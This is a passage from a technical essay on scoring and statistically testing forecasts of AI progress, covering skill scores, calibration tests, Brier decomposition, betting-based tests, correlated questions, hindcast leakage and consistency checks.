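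### Baselines and skill scores

A CRPS of 4.2 means little until we know how hard the question was. A skill score compares the forecaster with a reference forecast on the same questions. For a score where zero is perfect and lower is better,

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score) / (reference's average score).

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. In an example from Brier's paper, ten rain forecasts score 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the skill is 0.55. But nobody knew the 30% in advance. Against a long-run rain frequency of 20%, which a forecaster could have looked up, the reference scores 0.44 and the skill is 0.57.

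AI forecasters lack the long-run averages that weather forecasters compare themselves with, so their apparent skill depends on the reference used instead. Three invented references illustrate this for the benchmark forecast centred on 88 with a standard deviation of 10, which scored 4.2 when the outcome was 81.

| Reference | Its forecast | Its CRPS | Forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from last year | 70 | 11 | 0.62 |
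| Trend extrapolation | 85 | 4 | −0.05 |
| Crowd | Normal, mean 84, standard deviation 6 | 2.0 | −1.1 |

"No change" is too easy a reference forecast for most AI measurements, because beating it takes no insight. METR's time horizon has doubled at least every seven months or so since 2019, so a forecast of no change would typically be too low by a factor of three after one year. The 50% reference that Metaculus uses in its Baseline score for yes-or-no questions is similarly easy to beat when the question concerns an unlikely disaster.

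Trend extrapolation is a fairer default, because it tests whether the forecaster's judgement improved on drawing a line through the data. But the evaluator has to choose the line in advance. The 196-day and 89-day doubling times that METR published together lead to 80 and 2,100 hours by the end of 2027, so a forecaster who could choose the reference afterwards could pick the one that was easier to beat. The trend also needs a spread, which the evaluator can estimate from the same method's past errors. Without a spread, the trend gets no credit for uncertainty and is too easy to beat.

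The crowd's forecast is usually the hardest reference to beat. Metaculus says its Community Prediction, a median weighted toward recent forecasts, does better than most of its contributors. Paleka and colleagues want benchmarks to measure AI forecasters' advantage over the human crowd, partly because a language model can often look up the crowd's forecast and copy it. The crowd's forecast must date from the same day as the forecaster's, since a later one includes more news. For milestones with no measured trend, such as the first automated AI researcher, the crowd may be the only usable reference. Where both a trend and a crowd forecast exist, it makes sense to report the trend as the main reference and the crowd forecast beside it.

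Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, because the outcome changes the reference's score as well as the forecaster's. Suppose there is one question, the reference forecast is 20%, and the forecaster believes the probability is 50%. If the event doesn't happen, the reference's Brier score is only 0.04, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any error. The forecaster therefore maximizes their expected skill score by reporting about 6%. For the Brier skill score, this incentive fades as the number of independent questions grows, but AI forecasters rarely have many. Subtracting the reference's score instead of dividing by it solves the problem. The forecaster can't influence the reference, so the difference stays proper. Metaculus' Peer score works this way and is based on the average difference between a forecaster's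 log score and everybody else's.

### A study in which the choice of score reverses the ranking

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) reported that more capable language models were better forecasters on one proper score and worse on another. The researchers ran games of FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game, with AI players, stopped each game at some turn and gave language models a written report on its state. The models then forecast what would happen. Some questions were yes-or-no, such as whether the Romans would have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60. Matching questions asked for five percentiles of the amount itself. The researchers measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculated its rank correlation with forecasting accuracy.

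On the yes-or-no questions, scored by Brier, the correlation with capability was +0.45 across 27 models. On the questions about amounts, scored by CRPS, it was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest, across 28 models. The form of the question doesn't explain the reversal. For the four types of question where declines were common, the researchers also derived yes-or-no probabilities from the percentiles the models had already given. The correlation with capability was +0.50 when these probabilities were scored by Brier, and −0.50 when the percentiles themselves were scored by CRPS at the longest horizon.

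The problem was in the models' 90th percentiles. More capable models detected growth and extrapolated it further, which raised their 90th percentiles. When war or conquest ended the growth, those percentiles were far above the outcome. The CRPS accounts for the size of that gap, which a yes-or-no question with a single threshold does not measure. To test this explanation, the researchers simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention stopped them, and the correlation was −0.62. With linear growth and the same kind of drop, it was +0.61.

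The strategy-game result is not very precise, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. The reversal also appears in data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but the researchers chose those cases because the growth trend had broken. Their measles data are more convincing because they include all 1,339 usable seasons in US states from 1928 to 1962, regardless of severity. In those data, the correlation fell from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks. Telling the models what kind of data they were given helped in some domains but not in others. The newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, so later ones may behave differently. The CRPS gives great weight to a few huge overshoots when the units are raw amounts, so scoring in logarithms might weaken the effect.

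Forecasts of AI progress face the same problem because they involve rapid growth, and that trend could break. A forecaster who does well on "Will the time horizon pass 16 hours?" may still be very wrong about the chances of much higher values. Merrill and colleagues recommend adding a score that covers the whole distribution or asking yes-or-no questions at several high thresholds. For time horizons, these might be 16, 100 and 1,000 hours.

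### Wrong resolutions and all-or-nothing bets

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their honest probability, provided that the question is resolved correctly. If some resolutions are wrong, they do best by reporting the probability that the question will *resolve* yes, which is closer to 50% than the probability of the event. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for questions that one automated system resolved.

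A few wrongly recorded outcomes can reverse a ranking under the log score. Suppose 100 events all happen, but the evaluator records two of them as not having happened. One forecaster gave every event 99.9% and another gave every event 97%. The first was closer to the truth on all 100, yet their total log score is −13.9, against −10.0 for the second. Under the Brier score they nearly tie, with averages of 0.0200 and 0.0197. A forecaster can limit the damage by capping extreme probabilities and leaving the others unchanged. Paleka and colleagues calculate the best caps when the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For an error rate η, the lower cap is 2η/(1 + 2η) and the upper cap is one minus that, so a 5% error rate gives caps of about 9% and 91%. An evaluator can help by announcing limits on extreme probabilities beforehand and by checking the resolutions that hurt confident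 forecasters most, as long as the resolutions that helped them get the same check.

Rankings create another incentive, because the forecaster most likely to come first is often not the one with the best expected score. Paleka and colleagues show this with a hidden coin toss that biases a long series of later tosses. If the hidden coin lands heads, each later toss has a two-thirds chance of heads, and otherwise one third. Forecasters don't know how the hidden coin landed, so the honest forecast for every later toss is one half, which scores −0.69 per toss on the log score either way. A forecaster who always says two thirds averages −0.64 if the hidden coin landed heads and −0.87 if it landed tails, for an expected score of −0.75, which is worse than the honest forecaster's. But if one forecaster always says two thirds and another always says one third, then over enough tosses one of them will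 almost certainly finish first and the honest forecaster second.

In AI forecasting, the growth rate of capabilities is the equivalent of the hidden coin. Someone who answers 50 questions as if the 89-day doubling time were certain will probably finish near the top or near the bottom, depending on whether it is right. The winner may therefore be an overconfident forecaster who guessed right. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted that he shaped his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

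Metaculus now divides tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's summed Peer score, and pays nothing to those whose sum is negative. Metaculus considers this rule effectively proper for the best quarter of forecasters if a tournament has enough independent questions, and it gives less weight to highly correlated questions. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single development decides every result. Doing this for long-run AI forecasts would take decades, so an evaluator should publish the scores, name the developments that most of the questions depended on, and avoid declaring a winner.

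## Testing whether a score could be chance

A Brier score of 0.28 may come from a bad forecaster, or from a good one who had hard questions and some bad luck. An evaluator can start to tell these apart by calculating what score to expect if the forecaster's probabilities are correct, and how much the actual score would usually differ from that by chance.

Let p be the stated probability for one question. If p is right, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), the amount that remained for an honest report in the proof that the Brier score is proper. The two possible penalties, (1 − p)² and p², differ by 1 − 2p. The variance of a quantity with only two possible values is the product of their probabilities times the square of the gap between them, which here is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)². If the questions are independent, both results add up across questions:

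expected total = Σ p(1 − p), variance of the total = Σ p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)².

The test statistic z is the actual total minus the expected total, divided by the square root of the variance. With many questions, z roughly follows a standard normal distribution if the forecaster's probabilities are right. A large positive z suggests that the probabilities were too extreme, and a large negative z suggests that they were too close to 50%. *brier*, a manual page for the statistics program Stata, gives these formulas for the average penalty and credits them to Spiegelhalter's *Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials* (1986).

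The log score works the same way, except that the last factor in the variance becomes [ln(p/(1 − p))]². For the CRPS, simulation is usually easier. The evaluator draws thousands of sets of outcomes from the forecaster's own distributions, scores each set, and counts how many score at least as badly as the actual outcomes.

### Ten forecasts at 80%

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten independent AI milestones, and six arrive. Each hit adds 0.04 to the score and each miss adds 0.64, for a total of 2.8 and an average of 0.28. If the 80% forecasts are right, the expected total is 1.6, an average of 0.16. The variance of the total is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.576, so the standard deviation is 0.76. The actual total is 1.2 above the expected total, so z is 1.2/0.76, or about 1.6.

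Since all ten forecasts are the same, the score depends only on the number of hits. Under the binomial distribution, the exact chance of six or fewer hits is 12%, so about one in eight perfectly calibrated forecasters would do this badly or worse. The normal curve gives a probability of just under 6% for a z this high, which makes the evidence of overconfidence look fairly strong, but it is a poor approximation with only ten questions.

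Six hits out of ten are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any true probability from 26% to 88%, so the record doesn't show whether the forecaster's 80% was right or miscalibrated.

A power calculation gives the chance that a test will catch an error of a given size. With ten forecasts at 80%, an evaluator who accepts at most a 5% risk of a false alarm can reject the forecasts only if five or fewer milestones are reached. With 35 forecasts, the evaluator can reject them only if 23 or fewer are reached.

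| Right probability | Chance of rejection, 10 questions | Chance of rejection, 35 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no error) | 3% | 3% |
| 70% | 15% | 35% |
| 60% | 37% | 80% |
| 50% | 62% | 98% |

If the right probability was 60%, the ten-question test misses the error almost two-thirds of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time, the usual target for power, takes about 35 questions. An error of ten points is hard to detect even with 35 questions.

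Nobody's probabilities are exactly right, so a test with thousands of questions can detect errors too small to matter. If 10,000 events are each forecast at 80% and 79% of them happen, z is 2.5. An evaluator should therefore report the size of the error and its plausible range along with the test result.

### What the test misses

A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. If someone gives 50% to each of 100 milestones and all 100 arrive, their score exactly equals the expected score. The score's variance is zero, so the test can't assess this forecaster. Counting the milestones that arrived would show that the probabilities were much too low.

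More generally, the test can miss a forecaster whose probabilities are all too low. On a single question, the actual penalty minus the expected one equals (1 − 2p)(x − p), where x is again the outcome, 1 or 0. The factor 1 − 2p is positive for forecasts below 50% and negative for those above, so the errors on the two sides can cancel.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of 100 milestones, of which 90 arrive, and a 20% chance to each of another 100, of which 30 arrive. Then z is exactly zero, although the forecaster underestimated AI progress by ten percentage points in both groups. Counting the arrivals reveals the error, because the forecaster's probabilities implied 100 and there were 120, which is 3.5 standard deviations too many.

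Stata's own example has the same problem. A local pundit gave the probability that a team would win each of 20 basketball games. His probabilities averaged 48%, and the team won 65% of the games. His Brier score was 0.183. If his probabilities were right, the expected score was 0.206, so z was −0.6, which is not statistically significant. But his probabilities implied 9.6 wins and the team won 13, a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations.

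An evaluator should therefore calculate z and also compare the total number of events with the expected number. With enough data, the evaluator can also use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which makes that comparison within groups of similar probabilities. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), when researchers deliberately worsened the calibration of a well-calibrated classifier, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test gave stronger evidence of the change than z did.

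Forecasts of 0% and 100% also have zero variance, but one contrary outcome refutes them, assuming the question resolved correctly. *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities* (Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull, 2013) describes three heart specialists who estimated how often newborns with each of 27 heart diseases would show particular signs. Data on 200 babies later gave 3,944 answers to score. The estimates were generally reliable but somewhat too extreme, and 74 of the 3,210 events the specialists had given no chance happened. The specialists would have been far better calibrated if they had said 2% for all 3,210.

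### Murphy's decomposition

A bad score can also come from hard questions, or from a failure to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate these. The evaluator sorts N forecasts into groups with the same stated probability. Let group k contain n_k forecasts with probability p_k, and let o_k be the share of its events that happened. Let o be the share that happened overall. Then

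Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k(p_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term is the calibration error. The second is discrimination, which lowers the score when events happen more often in some groups than in others. The last term measures how hard the questions were. It depends only on the outcomes, and equals the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the overall frequency as its probability. It is highest when half the events happen.

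For the ten forecasts at 80%, the calibration error is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04, discrimination is zero because there is only one group, and the difficulty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total score is 0.28.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated but useless, for example by giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall frequency of "yes" outcomes. Paleka and colleagues warn that judging forecasters on calibration can penalise useful ones. For example, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) ran a simulation for *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with prices on the prediction market Polymarket. The best simulated forecaster had a larger calibration error than the simulated market (0.0107 against 0.0079), but it had better discrimination (0.0653 against 0.0581) and a better Brier score.

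With few forecasts, estimates of both calibration error and discrimination are too high. The observed frequency in each group differs from the right probability by chance, and because the gap is squared, differences in either direction add to the measured calibration error. In the extreme case where every forecast has a different probability, each forms its own group. Calibration error then equals the whole Brier score and discrimination equals the difficulty, however good the forecaster is.

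The basketball pundit's 20 forecasts, split into five groups of four, had a calibration error of 0.046. Stata's interpretation is that this shows some lack of fit and that the probabilities could be about 21 points off. But with groups this small, a perfectly calibrated pundit making the same forecasts would have an average calibration error of about 0.05 by chance, so 0.046 is no evidence of miscalibration.

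Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, measured the bias in larger samples by running 100 simulations of 250 forecasts with six possible probabilities. The estimates of calibration error and discrimination were each too high by about 0.003, against true values of 0.034 and 0.029. A correction by Ferro and Fricker removed most of this bias, although it can produce impossible negative values. The correction doesn't reduce the noise, and the estimated calibration error typically varied by 0.012 between simulations, about four times the bias. With a few dozen AI forecasts, it makes sense to sort them into two or three wide probability groups or to skip the decomposition.

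### Checking numerical forecasts by percentile

For a numerical forecast, the evaluator records where the outcome fell in the forecast distribution, as a percentile. The sample forecast of METR's longest time horizon had a median of 310 hours, and an outcome of 160 hours would fall at its 34th percentile. If a forecaster's distributions are right, the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100 over many questions, so half the outcomes fall below the median and a tenth fall above the 90th percentile.

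Too many outcomes fall near the 0th and 100th percentiles if the distributions are too narrow, and near the 50th if they are too wide. A forecaster who expects slower progress than occurs will find most outcomes above their medians. Dawid considers a case like this in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), where a forecaster learns that 80% of a very large number of independent quantities exceeded the stated medians. With 100 quantities, the chance of this is less than one in a billion if the medians were right. With ten it is 5%, and twice that if eight outcomes below the median would have surprised us equally.

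Evaluators often check only whether a stated interval contains the right share of outcomes, which can miss a consistent bias. If ten outcomes all fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles, all ten are inside the 80% interval, and the forecaster seems slightly too cautious. But if the medians were unbiased and the outcomes independent, the chance that all ten would be above the median is one in 1,024.

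Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, examined forecasts for 143 repeated experiments from four projects. Earlier researchers had centred their forecasts on the original result and checked how often the 95% interval contained the new one. In three of the projects, however, effects in the repeated experiments averaged only about half the size of the originals. Forecasts centred on the originals would therefore tend to be too high, and the percentiles would show the direction of the error as well as its frequency. Pawel and Held improved the forecasts by moving them towards zero, most of all where the original evidence was weak.

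The percentile check needs an actual measurement. If METR reported only a lower bound of 16 hours, the percentile could be anything from about 3 to 100.

### Comparing two forecasters

When two forecasters answer the same questions, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other on each question. This removes much of the effect of question difficulty, since a surprising outcome usually hurts both scores. The standard test, which Diebold and Mariano published in 1995, divides the average difference by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. The standard error can allow for correlation between successive differences, which can arise when forecast periods overlap.

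Suppose a rival gave 60% to each of the ten milestones that the first forecaster put at 80%. If six arrive, the rival's Brier score is 0.24 and the first forecaster's is 0.28. The rival gained 0.28 on each milestone that did not arrive and lost 0.12 on each that did. The average lead of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.06, so it is no evidence that the rival is better.

If 60% really was the right probability, the evaluator would need about 150 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the rival is better, even though 35 were enough to show that the first forecaster's 80% forecast was wrong. The rival has the better expected score whenever the right probability is below 70%, midway between the two forecasts. The evaluator therefore has to distinguish 60% from 70%, which is much harder than distinguishing it from 80%.

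Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive that if two forecasters give probabilities b and p for an event whose right probability is q, the variance of the difference between their Brier scores is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². If events have even odds and the typical disagreement is 15 percentage points, as they assume, detecting a true Brier score lead of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting a lead of 0.01 takes about 1,400. A lead of 0.02 is already large under these assumptions, because a rival that always gives the right probability would lead a market that is always 15 points off by 0.0225.

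Their simulation also shows how easily a real advantage can go undetected. Three of the simulated forecasters had such an advantage over the market. They based their answers on the true probabilities, with some error, and finished 0.003 to 0.005 ahead after about 350 questions, but none of these leads was statistically significant.

### Checking the record repeatedly

Long-run forecasts resolve a few at a time, so an evaluator will want to retest the record after each batch. Each test is another chance for a false alarm. If the evaluator applies an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points as the record grows, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about a 19% chance of failing at least once.

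Tests based on e-values avoid this. They work like a series of bets against the forecaster. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and, before each question resolves, picks a rival probability r. If the event happens, the stake is multiplied by r/p, and otherwise by (1 − r)/(1 − p). If p is right, the average multiplier is

p × r/p + (1 − p) × (1 − r)/(1 − p) = 1,

so the evaluator can't expect to make money. It follows from a theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore look after every question, stop at any time and reject the forecasts if the stake has reached 20.

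With forecasts of 80% and a rival probability r of 60%, each hit multiplies the stake by 0.75 and each miss doubles it. After six hits and four misses, the stake is 0.75⁶ × 2⁴ = 2.8, which is weak evidence against the forecaster. If the next ten questions also produce six hits and four misses, the stake reaches 8, and after 30 questions at the same rate it is 23, enough to reject the forecasts. An ordinary test planned in advance for exactly 20 questions would have rejected them sooner, because the chance of 12 or fewer hits out of 20 is only 3%. The betting test takes longer because it lets the evaluator check the results at any time. A bet on r = 60% will also lose money if the right probability is 95%, but the evaluator can split the stake between several rival values.

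Two pairs of statisticians have extended this approach to comparisons between forecasters. Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel test the hypothesis that one forecaster's expected score is at least as good as the other's on every question, and reject it if the bets against it pay off. Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas estimate the average difference in scores so far, with an interval that stays valid however often the evaluator checks it. An interval is more useful for AI forecasts because a wide one shows that the data can't yet distinguish between the forecasters.

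The 5% guarantee for the series of bets holds only if each probability is right given everything that has already resolved. A forecaster who updates before each question can meet this condition, but ten forecasts published on the same day meet it only if the questions are independent. If all ten depend on one assumed growth rate, an early miss makes later misses more likely, and the stake can reach 20 much more than 5% of the time, even though each probability was right on the day it was published.

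## Counting independent trials and finding more

The z of 1.6 for the ten forecasts at 80% depends on the milestones being independent, which AI milestones rarely are. One new model can pass a mathematics test, a coding test and a time-horizon threshold in the same week. The leading laboratories also train their models in similar ways, copy each other's successes and buy chips from the same few suppliers. A better training method therefore brings many milestones forward together, and a chip shortage would delay them together. Such events are called common shocks. Correcting a test can have the same effect, as when METR's fix of March 2026 lowered the time horizons of recent models all at once. Adding more questions about 2026 doesn't average out that year's common shocks, because the new questions are subject to the same ones.

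### The effective number of trials

Suppose that n questions each contribute a deviation from the expected score. Each deviation has variance σ², and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ² each, divided by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²]/n² = (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r).

For m independent questions the variance would be σ²/m. The correlated questions therefore carry as much information as

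m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective number of trials. For ten questions with r = 0.3 it is 10/3.7, or 2.7. The standard deviation of the total score is √3.7, or about 1.9, times what the independent calculation gave, so z falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. If some pairs are more closely related than others, the average correlation can stand in for r.

| Questions | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
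|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 19.3 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

As n grows, the effective number of questions approaches a limit of 1/r. At r = 0.3, fifty AI questions count as about three independent ones, and five hundred count as barely more. Showing that an 80% forecast should have been 60% takes about 35 independent questions. It takes 114 questions if r = 0.02, and no number is enough if r is above 0.029.

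A correlation of 0.3 isn't extreme. If two milestones each have a probability of 80%, it means that the arrival of one raises the probability of the other to 86%, and a miss lowers it to 56%. In general, if both milestones have probability p, and the second has probability c once the first has arrived, then r = (c − p)/(1 − p). It helps if forecasters state c when they record their forecasts, because a single history gives the evaluator almost no evidence for estimating r afterwards.

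Such a correlation could arise if each milestone has a 91% chance of arriving when progress is fast and a 36% chance when it is slow. If progress has an 80% chance of being fast, each milestone's overall chance is 80%. The chance of six or fewer arrivals out of ten is then 20%, compared with 12% if the milestones were independent. The false alarm rate of the earlier ten-question test rises from 3% to 18%.

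The r in the formula is the correlation between score deviations, which can differ from the correlation between events. If a forecaster gave 80% to one milestone and 20% to another, unexpectedly fast progress improves the Brier score for the first and worsens it for the second. These effects partly cancel in the total score, but they add up in the count of milestones that arrived. For a comparison of two forecasters, r is the correlation between the differences in their scores.

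Recruiting more forecasters doesn't raise the effective number of independent trials. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* cites a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence, as measured by performance in graduate exams, before 2040. More than 1,300 people had answered it, and their combined forecast was 96%. When the question resolves, one outcome will produce more than 1,300 scores, and everyone near 96% will score well or badly together. A larger crowd gives a better estimate of what forecasters believe, but no more evidence on how often events given 96% happen.

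### Metaculus' question weights

In 2024 Metaculus proposed a framework for comparing track records when question outcomes are correlated, and applied it to a tournament between AI forecasting programs, or bots, and professional human forecasters. An independent question gets a weight of 1. A hundred identical questions would get 1/100 each, so that together they count once. A question that the organisers ask again gets 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether one quantity will exceed each of several thresholds, each question gets

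log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1).

Three such questions together count as 1.5 questions, six as 2.4 and 64 as about six. For questions that are merely similar, Metaculus sets the weights by judgement and accepts that reasonable people might choose others.

Metaculus then runs an ordinary t-test with the total weight in place of the number of questions. It divides the weighted standard deviation of the score differences by the square root of the total weight, which widens the confidence interval. The weights also changed the bots' rankings. One bot rose from 13th to 6th because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as 1.5 forecasts. Another fell from 18th to 36th although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus took these swings as a sign of how much noise remained.

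Under this formula, the total weight keeps growing with the size of the group, whereas the effective number under equal correlation has a ceiling. Three questions that count as 1.5 imply r = 0.5, six that count as 2.4 imply r = 0.3, and 64 that count as six imply r of about 0.16. Metaculus' example of a group of 64 is the teams in a basketball championship, but the formula would give too much weight to 64 AI milestones that all depend on one growth rate. Metaculus says its method doesn't capture the full covariance between questions.

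### Resampling by cluster

An evaluator can also avoid guessing r by resampling whole clusters of questions. The evaluator first groups the questions so that a common shock mostly affects questions in the same cluster. A computer then draws clusters at random, with replacement, until it has as many as there were originally, and averages the scores of all the questions in them. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages is the interval. Drawing individual questions instead would ignore the correlation within clusters and make the interval too narrow.

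Suppose one forecaster leads another by an average of 0.03 in Brier score over 50 questions, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.08. If the questions were independent, the lead would be 2.7 standard errors, which looks convincing. But suppose they fall into five clusters of ten, with average leads of 0.06, 0.05, 0.05, 0.02 and −0.03. The standard error calculated from these five numbers is 0.016. With so few clusters, the 95% interval from a t-test extends 2.8 standard errors each way, from −0.02 to 0.08, so the lead could easily be chance.

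The example uses a t-test because resampling is unreliable with few units. If all five clusters favoured the same forecaster, every resample would too, although two equally good forecasters would produce such a one-sided result one time in 16. Metaculus, which resampled single questions, had this problem with a bot whose questions had a total weight of five. Resampling gave a range of −4 to 10 for the bot's average score, while the t-test gave −115 to 130. With fewer than about ten clusters, a t-test on cluster averages is safer.

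The choice of clusters matters more than the arithmetic. Grouping by benchmark family puts every question about METR's horizons in one cluster and every question about FrontierMath in another. This accounts for a faulty test that affects every question in its family, but not for a new model that does well on both benchmarks. Grouping by year accounts for the new model, but neighbouring years aren't independent, because a forecaster who assumes too slow a growth rate in 2026 will probably still assume it in 2027. Grouping by cause puts together the questions that depend on one development, such as a training method, the supply of chips or a new law. This comes closest to giving the evaluator independent clusters, but it relies on judgement, and someone who chooses the clusters after seeing the outcomes can choose them to get a preferred answer.

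It makes sense to define the clusters in the original record, repeat the calculation by year and by benchmark family, and report the widest interval. If one growth rate drives every question, there is only one cluster, so resampling can't measure luck and the evaluator needs more trials.

### Questions that resolve within two years

Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, so that organisers can track accuracy and give more weight to the better forecasters. Ten years of tournaments would contain 20 separate six-month periods or five two-year periods. Forecasters have to make new forecasts for each period. Paleka and colleagues use the 2024 American presidential election to show why. If all the forecasts were made before the election, its result affects questions in every later period, and spreading out the resolution dates doesn't make the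 trials independent.

Short-run questions provide more trials, but they are less relevant to long-run forecasts. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster who is well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores may be badly calibrated on human-level AI. They consider it an open problem how to use short-run records to weight long-run forecasts. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests that forecasters may even learn bad habits from short-run questions. "Things change more slowly than you expect" is good advice for the next three months but may be bad advice for the next 20 years. Similarly, if a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who always says 0% will have a better record than one who says 2% until it happens, and 55% of 30-year records will contain no catastrophe.

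There is little direct evidence on whether skill at short-run forecasting carries over to long-run forecasting. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave rise to the term "superforecaster", wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance by about five years out. Sempere contrasts this with a later paper by Tetlock and co-authors on slow-moving variables in world politics, in which experts' 25-year forecasts had a Brier score of 0.07. That is a low score, but if about 8% of the events happened, a forecaster who gave each one an 8% chance would also have scored 0.07. AI capabilities also aren't slow-moving, so even real skill on those questions might not carry over to them.

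More worryingly, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable language models gave better forecast distributions for growing quantities at short horizons but worse ones at long horizons. However, those horizons were only weeks or turns of a game, not years.

Organisers can first check whether forecasters' ranks on six-month questions predict their ranks on two-year questions, and later do the same for five-year questions. If six-month ranks don't predict two-year ranks, there is little reason to rely on them for ten-year questions.

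### Hindcasts

An evaluator can score a ten-year forecast today by running a hindcast, which means giving a forecasting method only the data available in 2016 and comparing its forecast with what happened in 2026. Long trials are still scarce, because the modern period of deep learning, usually dated from 2012, is too short to fit two ten-year trials that don't overlap.

Hindcasts also tend to look better than they should because later knowledge leaks into them. Paleka and colleagues document several ways this happens with language models. The choice of question can reveal the answer. If a test written in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be no, because a yes couldn't be confirmed until 2026. Search engines can also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned articles about American electoral politics, although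 the date acquired that meaning only in 2021. And a model's stated knowledge cutoff isn't reliable. One version of GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, responded that it didn't know when President Biden had met President Xi that year. After being told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date in mid-November. Paleka and colleagues can't rule out a good guess, since in October newspapers were already discussing a possible visit.

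Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports are also flawed, because newspapers report what happened far more than what didn't. On one such dataset, weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

Restated data can leak later information into a test whether or not it involves a language model. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a test of stock-picking methods on those databases uses numbers that no investor had at the time. METR's re-estimated horizons create the same problem. A hindcast from September 2025 should use the horizon METR had reported for GPT-5 by then, not the later estimate.

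Human analysts also bring later knowledge into a hindcast. Anyone who now tests trend extrapolation on time horizons since 2019 is using a measure that METR devised in 2025, and might never have heard of it if the points had not fallen near a line. An analyst who tries 20 growth models on the same history and publishes the best fit has the same advantage. The remedy is to use archived data, fix the method before running it and test it on several separate periods. For language models, it is much safer to test on events after the release date than on events after the stated training cutoff. If a method fails a hindcast run with these precautions, that is good evidence against it, but success may only show that it suits the one history we have.

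### Automatically generated questions

Computers can now do much of the slow work of writing good questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents read news articles and company forecasts, drafted questions, and rejected the vague or trivial ones. From about 2,500 source texts, the system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, all due to resolve by the end of 2025. After a human expert checked a random 100, the researchers estimated that about 4% of the questions should have been void, compared with roughly 8% historically on Metaculus, and that the automatic resolver made an error on about 5%. With a sample of 100, either rate could be as low as 1–2% or as high as 8–10%.

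There are fewer independent trials than questions. The researchers had a language model compare random pairs of questions within each topic, and it rated 70% of the pairs as completely different, but the outcomes of such questions can still share a cause. The set contains 121 questions on diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and one ceasefire could decide many of them. If the average correlation between their outcomes is only 0.1, the 121 questions provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

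We also can't learn much about AI forecasts from these questions, because none of the set's 12 topics is AI and every question resolved within about three months. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announced a plan, the answer to "will it happen within three months?" was almost always no. A forecaster who learns that rule will score well on this set, but the rule might mislead them over ten years. The same system could generate AI questions with a two-year deadline with little extra effort, apart from the wait for answers.

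### Logical consistency checks

An evaluator can check forecasts against each other before anything has happened. The probability of AGI by 2030 can't be higher than the probability by 2035, for example, and the chances that a milestone will and won't arrive must add up to one. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned rules of this kind into a score, namely the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. If a forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its not happening, the profit in a standard type of prediction market with a one-dollar subsidy is

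−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

It is zero when a + b = 1, and about one cent for 50% and 60%.

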